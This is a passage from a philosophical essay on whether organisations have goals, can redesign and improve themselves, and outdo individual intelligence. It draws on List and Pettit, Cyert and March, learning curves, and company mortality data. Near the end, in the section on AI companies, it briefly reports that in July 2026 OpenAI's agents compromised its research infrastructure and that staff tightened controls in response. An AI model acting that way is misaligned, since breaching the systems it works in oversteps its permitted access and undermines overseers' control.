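List and the philosopher Philip Pettit gave a reason in *Group Agency* (2011) to expect that members' views will not always explain the group's. Suppose the benefits office refers difficult cases to a panel of three. An applicant qualifies only if she is unable to work (p) and her income is below the limit (q).

| | p: unable to work | q: income below the limit | p and q: qualifies |
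|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member B | Yes | No | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member is consistent. B thinks the applicant cannot work but earns too much, and C thinks she is poor enough but fit to work. Yet one majority accepts that she cannot work, another accepts that she is poor enough, and a third rejects the claim that both are true. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. If the panel voted on all three questions, it would have to tell the applicant that she meets both requirements but does not qualify.

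A premise-based procedure avoids the contradiction for any combination of votes. The panel votes only on p and on q, and derives the answer to "p and q" by logic. It accepts both premises, so it pays her. But the panel's official view is then that she qualifies, although two of its three members believe she doesn't.

The panel could instead vote on the conclusion and adjust the premises to fit. It would then refuse her and have to reject either p or q, but the procedure doesn't determine which. Moen points out that the group may have no reason for its decision, which would be awkward for an office that has to defend its refusals on appeal.

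In one sense the panel's view is just the sum of its members' views, because their votes on p and q settle everything. But we cannot work out the panel's verdict from what the members think of that verdict. If C comes to agree with B that the applicant is unable to work but earns too much, the members still divide one to two on whether she qualifies, but the panel now rejects q by two votes to one and refuses her. The same opinions about whether she qualifies have led to opposite decisions. List and Pettit conclude that a group's attitudes depend on its members' attitudes taken together, but not issue by issue. They also show that the same difficulty arises with any plausible method that settles each issue separately, not only with majority voting.

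In an extreme version, which Moen takes from earlier work by Dietrich and List, the group reaches a conclusion that every member rejects. For example, the carmaker's engineers might have the authority to decide whether a new battery is ready, while its sales department decides whether a ready battery would justify a launch this year. The engineers think the battery is ready but don't think that justifies a launch this year. The sales staff think a ready battery would justify a launch but don't believe this one is ready. Everyone opposes launching, but the company launches because it combines the engineers' answer about the battery with the sales department's answer about the launch.

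An organisation that did this would be pursuing something that none of its members wanted, which is the kind of evidence most needed to show that organisations have goals of their own. Real managers would probably notice and call off the launch, though, and Moen grants that such cases are very special. A clerk following a two-line rule could also produce the same result. The dilemma shows that we sometimes need to know a group's procedure, as well as its members' opinions, to explain its decision, but this is far from showing that the group has a mind of its own.

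Moen's main objection concerns members who vote dishonestly. Three members of a political party vote on whether greenhouse gases cause global warming and on whether, if they do, the party should support cutting emissions. All three believe that the gases cause warming, but two oppose the cuts and vote that the gases do not cause warming, so that the procedure cannot commit the party to cutting emissions. The party then officially denies something every member believes. Someone who treated the party as an agent that forms its beliefs from the evidence would have predicted the opposite, and only the members' motives explain the result.

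List and Pettit know about this problem. They would like organisations to make it in members' interest to vote honestly, but they find no acceptable voting rule that guarantees this when the questions are logically connected. They fall back on encouraging members to care about the reasons for a decision as well as the result. Moen thinks this makes group agency an idealisation of little use for predicting how real groups behave.

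I think the objection shows that groups can be bad at forming beliefs, but not that they aren't agents. A party that regularly denies facts that count against its policies is quite predictable, even to someone who has never met a member. Many people reason in the same way. Moen replies that a person who ignores the evidence on climate change does not contain smaller agents who are misreporting their beliefs. That is true, but Dennett's test deliberately ignores what goes on inside. *Explaining collective agency* (2025) rejects that feature of the test for groups, arguing that members' own beliefs and intentions should be the main evidence for what a group believes and intends. On this view there are still group agents, but we cannot tell what they think without first finding out what their members think.

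### The view that only people have goals

Weber compared bureaucracy to a machine, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005), he denied that groups can think as groups or form the intentions that action requires. Several later theories try to explain what organisations do without attributing goals to them.

Richard Cyert and James March, in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), held that only the individuals in a group have goals. They described a firm as a coalition of managers, workers, shareholders, suppliers and customers who want different things. The members bargain over pay, budgets and policies, and the settlement tends to last because people treat last year's budget as a precedent. The settlement need not be consistent. A sales department wants many models and full warehouses, while the factory wants long runs of a single model.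 The firm often deals with the more pressing demand first and the other later, without ever reconciling them.

This seems to count against group agents, but Cyert and March also said that a theory of how organisations decide needs something at the level of the organisation that corresponds to an individual's goals. They used the coalition's settlement, stated as targets for production, inventory, sales, market share and profit. They began by denying that organisations have goals but found they needed a substitute, which gives some support to Premise 1.

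The sociologist Robert Merton described how an organisation's goals can change without anybody choosing new ones. In *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality* (1940), he argued that officials who have to follow rules come to value the rules for their own sake, a process he called the displacement of goals. He gave the example of Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. When Balchen applied for American citizenship, which required five years' continuous residence, officials ruled that he had failed to meet the condition because he had been in Antarctica on an American expedition.

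Merton explained this result by what happens to officials. Their training, hopes of promotion and loyalty to colleagues all encourage strict compliance, so each of them has the displaced goal. The fact that neither Congress nor the public wanted the result therefore doesn't show that the bureaucracy had acquired a goal of its own. Merton's essay offers illustrations rather than a systematic study, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

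Economists usually start from delegation. In a principal-agent problem, one person (the principal) relies on another (the agent) who has different interests and whose conduct the principal cannot fully observe. "Agent" here means someone who acts on another's behalf, as it does in law. Michael Jensen and William Meckling, in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), analysed a manager who owns part of the business. A manager who owns all of it and spends $100,000 on a needlessly grand office loses $100,000. If the manager sells 80% of the shares, the same office costs the manager only $20,000, and the other shareholders bear the rest. They can pay for audits or bonuses to discourage such spending, but these never remove the problem completely.

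Jensen and Meckling concluded that a firm is a legal fiction that connects many contracts. In their view, asking what a firm wants makes no more sense than asking what the wheat market wants. The comparison seems overdone, because a firm, unlike a wheat market, has a budget and a board that can compare a manager's spending with the company's plan and replace the manager. If everyone in a firm simply did what suited them, there would be no such plan.

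The most recent philosophical attack, Spiegel's *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (2026), draws on the anthropologist Michael Tomasello's work on how human cooperation evolved. Early humans learned to hunt antelope together by forming a common aim and taking different roles in pursuing it. Later, shared norms allowed strangers to cooperate in much larger groups. Spiegel argues that the individuals in such cases synchronise their intentions, and that we need not suppose an additional agent comes into existence.

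Spiegel then rejects three arguments that List and Pettit give for group agents. One is that describing a group as a single agent is simpler. Spiegel replies that simplicity is a matter of convenience, and compares group agency to the laws of thermodynamics, which describe a gas more simply than an account of every particle but reduce entirely to such an account. The comparison is good, but it doesn't support the conclusion. Physicists explain temperature by the motion of particles without concluding that gases have no temperature. A company's goals could be just as real even if we could explain them completely by what its members do.

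Another argument relies on the discursive dilemma. Spiegel objects that List and Pettit postulate a group mind to resolve conflicting votes, when we could just as well say that the members failed to form a group view, or that they agreed to accept whatever the procedure produced. This seems right for a panel that meets once, but it is less convincing for an organisation whose members joined long after anyone agreed to the procedure and may not know what it is.

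The remaining argument is that we need group agents to hold them responsible. After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy obtained the data of about 87 million Facebook users, American regulators fined Facebook about five billion dollars. Spiegel correctly observes that such a penalty falls on individuals, who may include employees and shareholders who knew nothing about the matter, and that the usefulness of fining a company does not prove that it has intentions. Tallant and Pouryousefi's *From Trust to Corporate Agency* argues that corporations are agents because people speak and behave as if they trust them, and trust is generally thought to require a moral agent. Spiegel's second point weakens this argument too, since people may be wrong about what they are trusting.

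### Aggregated and conglomerated agency

Both sides can accept that groups do things, but they disagree about what kind of agency this involves. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, calls a group's agency "aggregated" if its actions are only the sum of what its members do, and "conglomerated" if the organisation is itself an agent.

The terms go back to the philosopher Peter French. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he called a mere collection of people an aggregate, and an organisation whose identity is more than the identities of its members a conglomerate. Replacing one person in a lynch mob makes it a different mob, but a university remains the same university when a new class arrives. French thought conglomerates have three features that aggregates lack: procedures for making decisions, enforced standards of conduct that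 are stricter than those outside, and defined roles that give some members power over others. The organisation chart and the rules for making decisions turn the acts of individuals into a corporate act. For example, seven directors raising their hands at a properly convened meeting can count as the company buying a factory.

The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objected that a corporation only carries out what its members intend. He argued that people have real intentions because they have conscious minds, and that a corporation does not gain any when we attribute them to it by analogy or the law treats it as if it had them. If intentions require consciousness, French's rules and charts cannot give a corporation intentions, and the question becomes whether an organisation could be conscious.

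Pfeiffer, in *The Central Distinction in the Theory of Corporate Moral Personhood*, thinks organisations differ from crowds only in degree. His example is the neighbours of Kitty Genovese, whom a man murdered in New York in 1964. The standard account of the time was that they looked on passively, though later research found this to be exaggerated. French regarded the neighbours as an aggregate, but Pfeiffer replies that even they may have had rudimentary versions of all three features. A woman on the second floor might have looked to the man on the third for a cue, and everyone might have wanted to stay on good terms with the building's manager.

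Pfeiffer also doubts that we can sort groups by whether they survive a change of members. Retired employees of Gulf Oil may say that it "just isn't the same company", and he thinks whether they are right depends partly on why we are asking. It is the same company for debt or taxation, but retirees who want no share in the blame for a recent crime may reasonably say that it isn't. Generalised strong AI requires an organisation to be able to outlast its members, and Pfeiffer's argument makes it less clear whether one can. But even if organisations differ from other groups only in degree, the difference can be large. Gulf Oil could replace its entire staff over forty years and go on honouring its contracts, which no group of neighbours could do.

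### Why a firm need not maximise anything

An agent can have goals and still be poor at pursuing them. Some theorists think that there is a limit to this, because an agent whose choices are sufficiently rational must behave as if it were maximising a single quantity. They appeal to what are often called coherence theorems. In the best-known one, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent choosing between gambles, and imposed four conditions on its preferences:

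- Completeness: given any two gambles, it prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers x to y and y to z, it prefers x to z.
- Continuity: if it prefers x to y and y to z, some gamble between x and z is exactly as good as y.
- Independence: if it prefers x to y, it also prefers a gamble that gives x with some probability, and otherwise z, to one that gives y with the same probability, and otherwise z.

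If an agent meets all four conditions, we can assign a number $u(x)$, called a utility, to each outcome $x$ so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility:

$$\sum_{x} p(x)\,u(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of outcome $x$ under the gamble. The theorem is conditional, so it is no evidence that a given firm meets the conditions. It also does not identify $u$ with profit or anything else an accountant could measure.

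Groups can easily fail to meet the transitivity condition. Three directors have to choose between building a factory, cutting prices and paying a dividend.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Factory | Price cut | Dividend |
| Ben | Price cut | Dividend | Factory |
| Cara | Dividend | Factory | Price cut |

Ana and Cara prefer the factory to the price cut. Ana and Ben prefer the price cut to the dividend. Ben and Cara prefer the dividend to the factory. Each director's ranking is transitive, but majority voting gives the board an intransitive one, in which the factory beats the price cut, the price cut beats the dividend, and the dividend beats the factory. No utilities could represent that ranking, because the factory's utility would have to be higher than itself.

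The chair can exploit the cycle by choosing the order of the votes. If the board first compares the price cut with the dividend, the price cut wins and then loses to the factory. If it first compares the factory with the price cut, the factory wins and then loses to the dividend. Such cycles are fairly uncommon in a group this small. Three directors can rank three options in 216 ways, and 12 of these, about 6%, produce a cycle. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that changing the voting rule cannot eliminate the problem. With three or more options, any rule that always gives a transitive group ranking must sometimes fail to follow a unanimous preference, let the ranking of two options depend on how members rank the others, or make one member a dictator.

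The Understanding Society blog post *Deficiencies of practical rationality in organizations* extends Arrow's result by analogy. It suggests that no organisational design can guarantee a high degree of consistency and rationality in how large organisations form beliefs, make policy or carry it out. The analogy is suggestive, but Arrow's theorem does allow for consistency under a dictator. A company whose chief executive makes every decision can be as consistent as that person is, but it would then have no preferences of its own. Moen likewise argues that the attitudes of a group under a dictator are just the dictator's.

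Defenders of the coherence theorems answer that inconsistent agents lose money. Our board might pay a small fee to swap the factory for the dividend, another to swap the dividend for the price cut, and a third to get the factory back. It would end up where it started, but poorer. That gives the board a reason to change, but it could avoid the loss by refusing to reopen decisions, without acquiring a utility function.

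Groups can also avoid such losses without having complete preferences. If two owners each have a veto, and one wants growth while the other wants safety, the firm will keep its current strategy. It has no preference between the two strategies, but it isn't indifferent either, since a small improvement to one would not persuade both owners to switch. Yet nobody can drain the firm's money through a series of bad trades, because it makes only trades that both owners want. John Wentworth discusses groups of this kind in *Why Subagents?* (2019). Elliott Thornley argues more generally in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023) that no theorem shows that agents must maximise expected utility to avoid exploitation.

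Like the theorems, competition doesn't guarantee that firms will maximise profit. As the economist Armen Alchian pointed out in 1950, a firm needs only to make a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, and a benefits office can survive without making any profit at all.

### How organisations decide

The economist and political scientist Herbert Simon thought that neither people nor organisations could maximise in practice, because they know too little and cannot calculate enough. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described someone selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller can take the first offer that is high enough, without estimating the chances of every possible offer. The seller raises the standard if good offers come easily and lowers it if they don't. Simon later named this "satisficing".

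The 1955 paper was theoretical, but a year later Cyert, Simon and Donald Trow published a study of a company deciding whether to use electronic data-processing equipment. The managers had to look for options and find out about their consequences, and they had no single measure, such as profit, by which to compare the options.

Cyert and March went further and tried to predict a firm's decisions exactly. They studied how one department of a large store set its prices, and wrote the rules into a computer program. For ordinary goods, the buyer divided the cost by 0.6 and moved the result to the nearest price ending in 95 cents. An item that cost the store $6 would come to $10 and sell for $9.95. The program predicted the price to the penny for about 95% of a sample of nearly 200 items. The study raises a difficulty for List, who cites the theory of the firm as evidence for Premise 1. The rule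 alone is enough to predict these prices, and predicting from such a rule is what Dennett calls taking the design stance. Treating the store as a rational agent that maximises profit would have been more work and less accurate.

In *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (1972), Michael Cohen, March and Johan Olsen described much less orderly organisations, which they called "organised anarchies". In these organisations, such as universities, people disagree about the goals, do not understand how the organisation gets its results, and drift in and out of decisions. The three treated a decision as an occasion for choice, such as a meeting, into which people throw whatever problems and favourite solutions they have at the time.

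A computer simulation of such an organisation had ten decision-makers facing ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. Each choice took more effort with every problem attached to it. The simulation covered 324 combinations of workload, rules about who could deal with what, and other conditions. Choices quite often solved the problems attached to them, but in most conditions people more often made a choice before any problem had become attached to it, or after its problems had moved to another choice. Important choices were less likely to solve problems than unimportant ones.

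The simulation shows how an organisation would behave under its assumptions, but not how many organisations meet them. If a university does decide in this way, we cannot infer its goals from what it does, because its decisions depend on who happened to be present and what else was on the agenda.

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison explained the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in three ways. The Soviet Union had secretly installed nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the United States responded with a naval blockade. Allison first treated each government as a single rational actor. On this account, the Soviet Union hoped to make up for its weakness in long-range missiles, and President Kennedy chose the blockade because it was firm but left room for further steps.

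That does not explain why the Soviets shipped the missiles in great secrecy but then built the launch sites without camouflage, in a layout that American analysts recognised from photographs of sites in the Soviet Union. A single mind with a plan to surprise the Americans is unlikely to have done both. Allison's second explanation, organisational routine, accounts for both. The organisation that transported the missiles was used to secrecy, while the crews that built the sites did what they had always done at home, where they had no need to hide them.

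Allison's third explanation was political bargaining. Many of Kennedy's advisers at first favoured an air strike, but Robert Kennedy and the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed for restraint, and after days of argument the blockade prevailed. On this account, no single person's reasoning produced the decision.

Allison had to rely heavily on participants' accounts because the tapes of Kennedy's meetings and many Soviet records were not yet public. A revised edition with Philip Zelikow appeared in 1999. Critics have also said that his rational-actor model was too simple, which biased the comparison against it. The case is still a good test of List's argument, because List uses the Cold War superpowers as examples. The results are mixed. We need something like a Soviet goal to explain why there were missiles in Cuba at all, but that goal does not help explain why they were not camouflaged.

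### Which organisations are agents

If agents had to maximise, people would not be agents either, since they satisfice all the time and sometimes have circular preferences. A more reasonable standard follows from Premise 1. An organisation is rational enough to be an agent if its goals explain some important part of its behaviour better than its routines alone or its members' separate aims do. It may contradict itself, as long as it corrects at least some of the contradictions that get in the way of its goals.

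By this standard, large corporations and government agencies usually qualify. They have plans that outlast the people who wrote them, check their results against those plans, and give orders when the two diverge. A court also qualifies, within its narrow range of business, and is probably more consistent than most, because its judges have to give reasons that fit their earlier ones. A firm that does whatever its founder says does not qualify, since the founder's goals explain everything it does. A shell company also fails, because it doesn't represent or pursue anything.

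List counts universities as group agents, but if Cohen, March and Olsen are right, a university may have no stable goals that explain its larger decisions, even while its admissions office competently pursues a target for student numbers. The same is true to some extent of governments. In 1962 the Soviet state acted coherently enough to send missiles to Cuba, but not to hide them once they arrived. It is often better to ask which part of an organisation is an agent, and in which decisions, than to give one answer for the whole.

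The department store example shows the difference between following a routine and pursuing a goal. The department had sales targets, and when it was missing them, its staff marked goods down and looked for ways to sell more. This was rational only in a limited way, but we need the targets to explain it. If the buyer had gone on dividing costs by 0.6 while the goods piled up unsold, there would have been a routine but no sign of a goal.

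## Can an organisation redesign and improve itself?

A department store that marks down its unsold coats still works exactly as it did before. If it keeps missing its sales targets, it may have to change itself instead, and it can do so in at least five ways:

- Rules: it starts dividing costs by 0.65 instead of 0.6, which lowers every price.
- Structure: it moves pricing from the buyers to a central office.
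- Staff: it replaces a buyer who misjudges fashions.
- Tools: it installs software that forecasts demand.
- The procedure for making changes: it lets any branch try out a new pricing rule for three months and adopts the rule everywhere if sales rise. Before, only the directors could change the rule.

A self-modifying organisation must be able to change at least its rules and structure, which are the closest thing it has to a program. Replacing staff isn't enough, since every organisation does that when somebody retires, and the new staff may follow the old rules. A new tool counts as self-modification if it takes over judgements that people or rules used to make, so a faster till doesn't count. In the stronger sense of the term, the organisation must also improve its procedure for making changes, so that each improvement helps with the next.

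Most large organisations redesign themselves all the time by rewriting rules and reorganising departments. It is harder to show that these changes make them more capable.

### Whether a firm can make itself cleverer

Sebastian Benthall has argued that many organisations are already more intelligent than individual people and work to become more so. They hire analysts and use software to make better decisions, and if they can raise the money, they can also buy computing power and fund AI research. Benthall counts an organisation's computers as part of it, so its capacity for thought is not limited to its members' brains.

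Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist best known for warning about superintelligent AI, takes the opposite view in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. He argues that people do almost all of a corporation's thinking, and that it cannot improve the basic algorithms of their brains. Companies that try something similar tend to slow themselves down with internal regulations. An AI could revise its own workings at a much lower level, then use the improved version to make the next revision.

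Yudkowsky also thinks that corporations show little interest in thinking better. His example is the internal prediction market, in which employees trade contracts that might pay one dollar if a product ships by June. A price of 30 cents means that the traders put the chance at roughly 30%. He says that "extremely few" corporations have set up such markets, perhaps because the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers. He gives no figures for this, but firms without these markets do seem to be missing out on better forecasts. In *Corporate Prediction Markets* (2015), Bo Cowgill and Eric Zitzewitz report that markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed third firm improved on the forecasts of the firms' own experts, reducing the mean squared error by up to 25%.

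Still, firms have adopted many other aids to thought, from double-entry bookkeeping to spreadsheets, so their neglect of one good tool doesn't show a general lack of interest. The argument about brains is better, but it doesn't rule out improvement. A program usually can't alter the processor it runs on, yet better programs have made the same processors far more useful. Similarly, a company can change what its engineers work on, whom they talk to and who checks their results, even if it can't change how they think. The important question is how much such changes can improve the company before its engineers' brains become the limit.

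### Learning curves

Factories provide some of the best evidence on this, because they make the same thing repeatedly and keep records. Their costs often follow a learning curve:

$$y = a x^{-b}$$

Here $x$ is the number of units the factory has made so far, $y$ is the cost of the latest one, $a$ is the cost of the first, and $b$ measures how fast costs fall. Each time $x$ doubles, the cost is multiplied by $2^{-b}$. If that number is 0.8, engineers call it an 80% curve. On this curve, a factory whose first aircraft took 100,000 hours of labour would need 80,000 for the second, 64,000 for the fourth and 51,200 for the eighth. Hirschmann (1964) reported that fighters, bombers and transport planes all had curves of about 80%.

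Organisations learn at very different rates. *Learning curves in manufacturing* (Argote and Epple, 1990) reports that some become much more productive with experience, while others show little or no learning. In 1984 John Dutton and Annie Thomas compiled 108 learning curves from field studies. The most common values were around 80%, which means that unit costs fell by about 20% each time cumulative output doubled. A few were above 100%, which means that costs rose as the organisation gained experience.

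A falling cost curve doesn't show whether the organisation or its workers have learned. Hirschmann noticed that costs fall faster in operations where people set the pace, such as assembling an airframe, than in those where machines do. Part of the gain may come from workers getting quicker with practice, which involves no redesign of the factory.

The gains can also fade. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, compared several organisations and concluded that they quickly lose knowledge gained through production. The best-known case is American shipbuilding in the Second World War. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post, cites early estimates that shipyards lost 15% to 25% of their knowledge a month, which would halve it in two to four months. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, reconstructed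 the data from sources in the National Archives and found much slower forgetting. At the revised rate of 3% to 6% a month, shipyards would take one to two years to lose half their knowledge. The Minneapolis Fed reports that Kleiner and colleagues, who studied aircraft manufacturing, think organisational forgetting itself is overstated, and that better data and a fuller model of production explain much of it.

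The shape of the curve counts against self-improvement in the strong sense, whatever the rate of forgetting, because performance improves at a decreasing rate, as Lapré notes. On an 80% curve, the factory gets its first 20% saving by making a second aircraft. After the eighth aircraft, it has to make eight more to save another 20%. A factory that was getting better at improving would need fewer extra aircraft for each saving.

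### Why organisations resist change

The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that successful organisations are likely to be bad at redesigning themselves. In *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), they pointed out that customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they do. To be reliable, an organisation has to reproduce its structure day after day, and the routines that make this possible also make the structure hard to change. Organisations with a lot of inertia therefore tend to survive. They used "inertia" to mean that an organisation changes more slowly than its surroundings, not that it never changes.

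They expected inertia to be strongest in an organisation's core, meaning its stated goals, forms of authority, basic technology and marketing strategy. In their theory, changing the core is dangerous because it destroys the routines that made the organisation reliable and leaves it as vulnerable as a new one.

Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested the theory in *Resetting the Clock* (1993), using records of 1,011 Finnish newspapers from 1771 to 1963. A newspaper was more likely to fail just after a major change, and the added risk declined with time. Some of these newspapers may have changed because they were already in trouble, which would make change look more harmful than it was. The result still gives managers good reason to be cautious, and we would not expect it from a system that was skilled at modifying itself.

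### How long companies last

If companies learned to survive, their risk of disappearing should fall as they age, and if they became rigid, it should rise. Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, looked for either pattern in 26,561 companies listed on North American stock markets between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born in the year it first reported sales and as dead when it stopped reporting them.

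They found that the risk hardly depended on age. With a constant yearly risk $\lambda$, the share of companies that survive for $t$ years is

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

and half of them are gone after $(\ln 2)/\lambda$ years. One estimate put $\lambda$ at 0.058, which gives a half-life of about 12 years. Two methods that do not assume a constant risk gave between 10 and 11. Counting only companies that died within the period gave 7, but this leaves out the longest-lived ones. The half-life was similar in all sectors of business, although companies that started out larger lasted longer.

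The risk could stay constant with age because every company improves and its competitors improve just as fast, so a constant risk doesn't show that companies fail to learn to survive. Even if no company ever learned anything, the risk should fall somewhat with age, because the weakest would disappear first and leave the stronger ones.

A bigger difficulty is that the study counts mergers and acquisitions as deaths. They accounted for 45.1% of the total, compared with 4.5% for bankruptcy and 3.5% for liquidation. A company that another firm buys for its excellent engineers has not failed, and much of its expertise may survive inside the buyer. The study is therefore better evidence about how long companies remain separate than about whether they adapt.

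The formula also underestimates how many firms survive to a very old age. With a risk of about 0.1 a year, only about 4,500 of 100 million companies would reach the age of 100, and none would reach 200. Yet some firms in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese firm founded in 578, went into liquidation only in 2006.

### Adaptation or replacement

An industry can improve even if none of its firms do, because better firms can replace worse ones. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan (2006) found that virtually all the growth in labour productivity in American retailing in the 1990s came from new, more productive shops displacing much less productive ones that closed. Their earlier work had found that improvement within existing plants contributed far more in manufacturing than improvement within existing shops did in retailing.

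But many of the new shops belonged to national chains, and a chain that replaces an old branch with an efficient one has itself adapted. So whether we see adaptation or replacement depends partly on whether we look at the company or the shop. Either way, most individual shops did little to improve themselves.

If replacement is so common, then perhaps natural selection designs organisations, much as it designed eyes and wings. ialdabaoth's remark that bureaucracies "have evolved" hints at this. Yudkowsky argued against the idea in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He started from Price's equation, a basic result in evolutionary biology:

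$$\Delta \bar{z} = \operatorname{Cov}(w, z)$$

Here $z$ is some characteristic, $\Delta \bar{z}$ is the change in its average from one generation to the next, and $w$ is relative fitness, the number of offspring compared with the average. $\operatorname{Cov}$ is the covariance, which is large when individuals with more of the characteristic also have many more offspring. This simple form of the equation applies when offspring inherit the characteristic faithfully.

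Suppose half of all firms have a research laboratory, and that firms with laboratories produce 1.2 spin-off companies each while the others produce 0.8. The covariance between having a laboratory and the number of spin-offs is 0.1. If every spin-off copies its parent, the share of firms with laboratories rises from 50% to 60% in one generation and passes 98% after ten. Now suppose that selection is equally strong, but a spin-off copies its parent only 60% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. The share rises to 52% in the first generation and never reaches 53%, because inaccurate copying cancels most of the effect of selection.

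Yudkowsky thinks that real firms copy themselves poorly. Much of a company's character comes from its senior people, and chief executives "cannot divide themselves by fission". If a company's descendants no longer resemble it after about four generations, selection can't accumulate improvements for longer than that. DNA copying, by contrast, makes roughly one error per hundred million letters in each generation. Evolution needs that accuracy because a gene that gives a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread, and only then can natural selection build on it.

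Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the firms we see are more competent on average. Yudkowsky compares this to how we see more long-lived stars than short-lived ones. Stars don't pass on their longevity, so they don't develop complicated features that make them burn longer. He concludes that a firm's complicated features come mainly from the people who design them, and that bankruptcy only filters the results.

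One reader objected that firms copy each other's successful ideas without having any offspring. This is true, but another reader answered that they do it slowly. American manufacturers had been hearing about statistical quality control since the 1930s, but few had adopted it by the late 1980s. Some firms also copy themselves far better than Yudkowsky allowed. A fast-food chain reproduces its restaurants from a detailed manual, and Intel has a policy called "Copy Exactly!" for reproducing its chip factories. But people wrote the manual and decide what to change in it, so neither objection refutes Yudkowsky's conclusion about where the design comes from.

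### When a firm builds its own cognitive parts

Most companies choose which software to buy but rely on its suppliers to improve it. An AI company, by contrast, builds systems that do some of its thinking and uses them to build their successors. Yudkowsky's argument about brains does not apply to these systems, because the company can change every part of them.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, completed research tasks on their own.

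| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents remained weak in research judgement, software quality, planning experiments and reliability. Work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. OpenAI also warned that researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, which may account for part of the rise.

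The main ideas still came mostly from people. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with all the central ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which followed two months later, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had identified key insights.

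An organisation that completes more tasks does not necessarily improve faster. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) points out that the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of the company's researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. If agents did 80% of the work instantly and people still had to do the other 20%, research would go at most five times as fast.

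The best evidence of actual acceleration comes from Anthropic, a rival company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though it considered that figure very uncertain, and it ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful before the report was published. The measure also relies on tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the improvement.

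Open-ended research is harder to verify, and agents have done worse at it. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, describes a test that gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, six days and thousands of dollars to spend. The original authors, who knew that AI had written the new versions, rejected both. The agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within a day and responded to criticism mostly by adding caveats.

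Despite these weaknesses, Anthropic's acceleration is a better example of self-modification in the strong sense than anything in the research on factories. Factories improve more slowly as they gain experience, whereas Anthropic's earlier improvements seem to have sped up its later ones.

But people still control the procedure for making changes. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In response, the people in charge changed the company's tools, rules and staffing. They shut down the service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions, and began to require stronger evidence that models were behaving as intended throughout training. They also moved researchers into safety work.

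If AI agents eventually took over these decisions and also chose the research questions, the company's self-improvement would no longer depend on its people. The system improving itself would then be mostly software. It might well be strong AI in the sense of general ability, but it would be little evidence that a company of human beings is strong AI.

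## Is an organisation more intelligent than a person?

A company that rarely improves itself could still be more intelligent than any of its employees. A large law firm, for example, has more legal knowledge than any one lawyer. But a pocket calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic without being more intelligent, so we first have to decide how many kinds of problem an organisation must be good at to count as more intelligent than a person.

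### Which skills count

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, defined a superhuman intelligence as an agent at least as good as humans at almost every skill they use to achieve their goals. These skills include proving theorems, playing chess, manipulating people and composing music. He accepted that some organisations are better than the median person at certain things, such as drilling for oil, but thought that none was as good as people at everything.

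Sebastian Benthall answered that only skills relevant to an entity's own goals should count. If an oil company has no use for a symphony, its inability to write one doesn't make it less intelligent.

Muehlhauser's standard easily excludes the calculator, but Benthall's may count it as intelligent. If the calculator's goal is to do arithmetic, it excels at every relevant skill. Benthall could reply that calculators have no goals. That reply is less convincing for a chess program, because we predict its moves best by assuming that it wants to win. By Benthall's standard, the program would count as highly intelligent although it can only play chess.

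The oil company fails Muehlhauser's test because it can't write a symphony. This seems too strict, since most people can't write one either and the company could hire a composer. The company passes Benthall's test, and has a stronger case for passing than the chess program, because finding and selling oil takes geology, engineering, finance, law and diplomacy. Its goal of making money is also so general that almost any skill might become relevant. If its wells ran dry, for example, it could go into music publishing and would then need to recognise a good symphony. The two tests are therefore much closer for a company than for a chess program.

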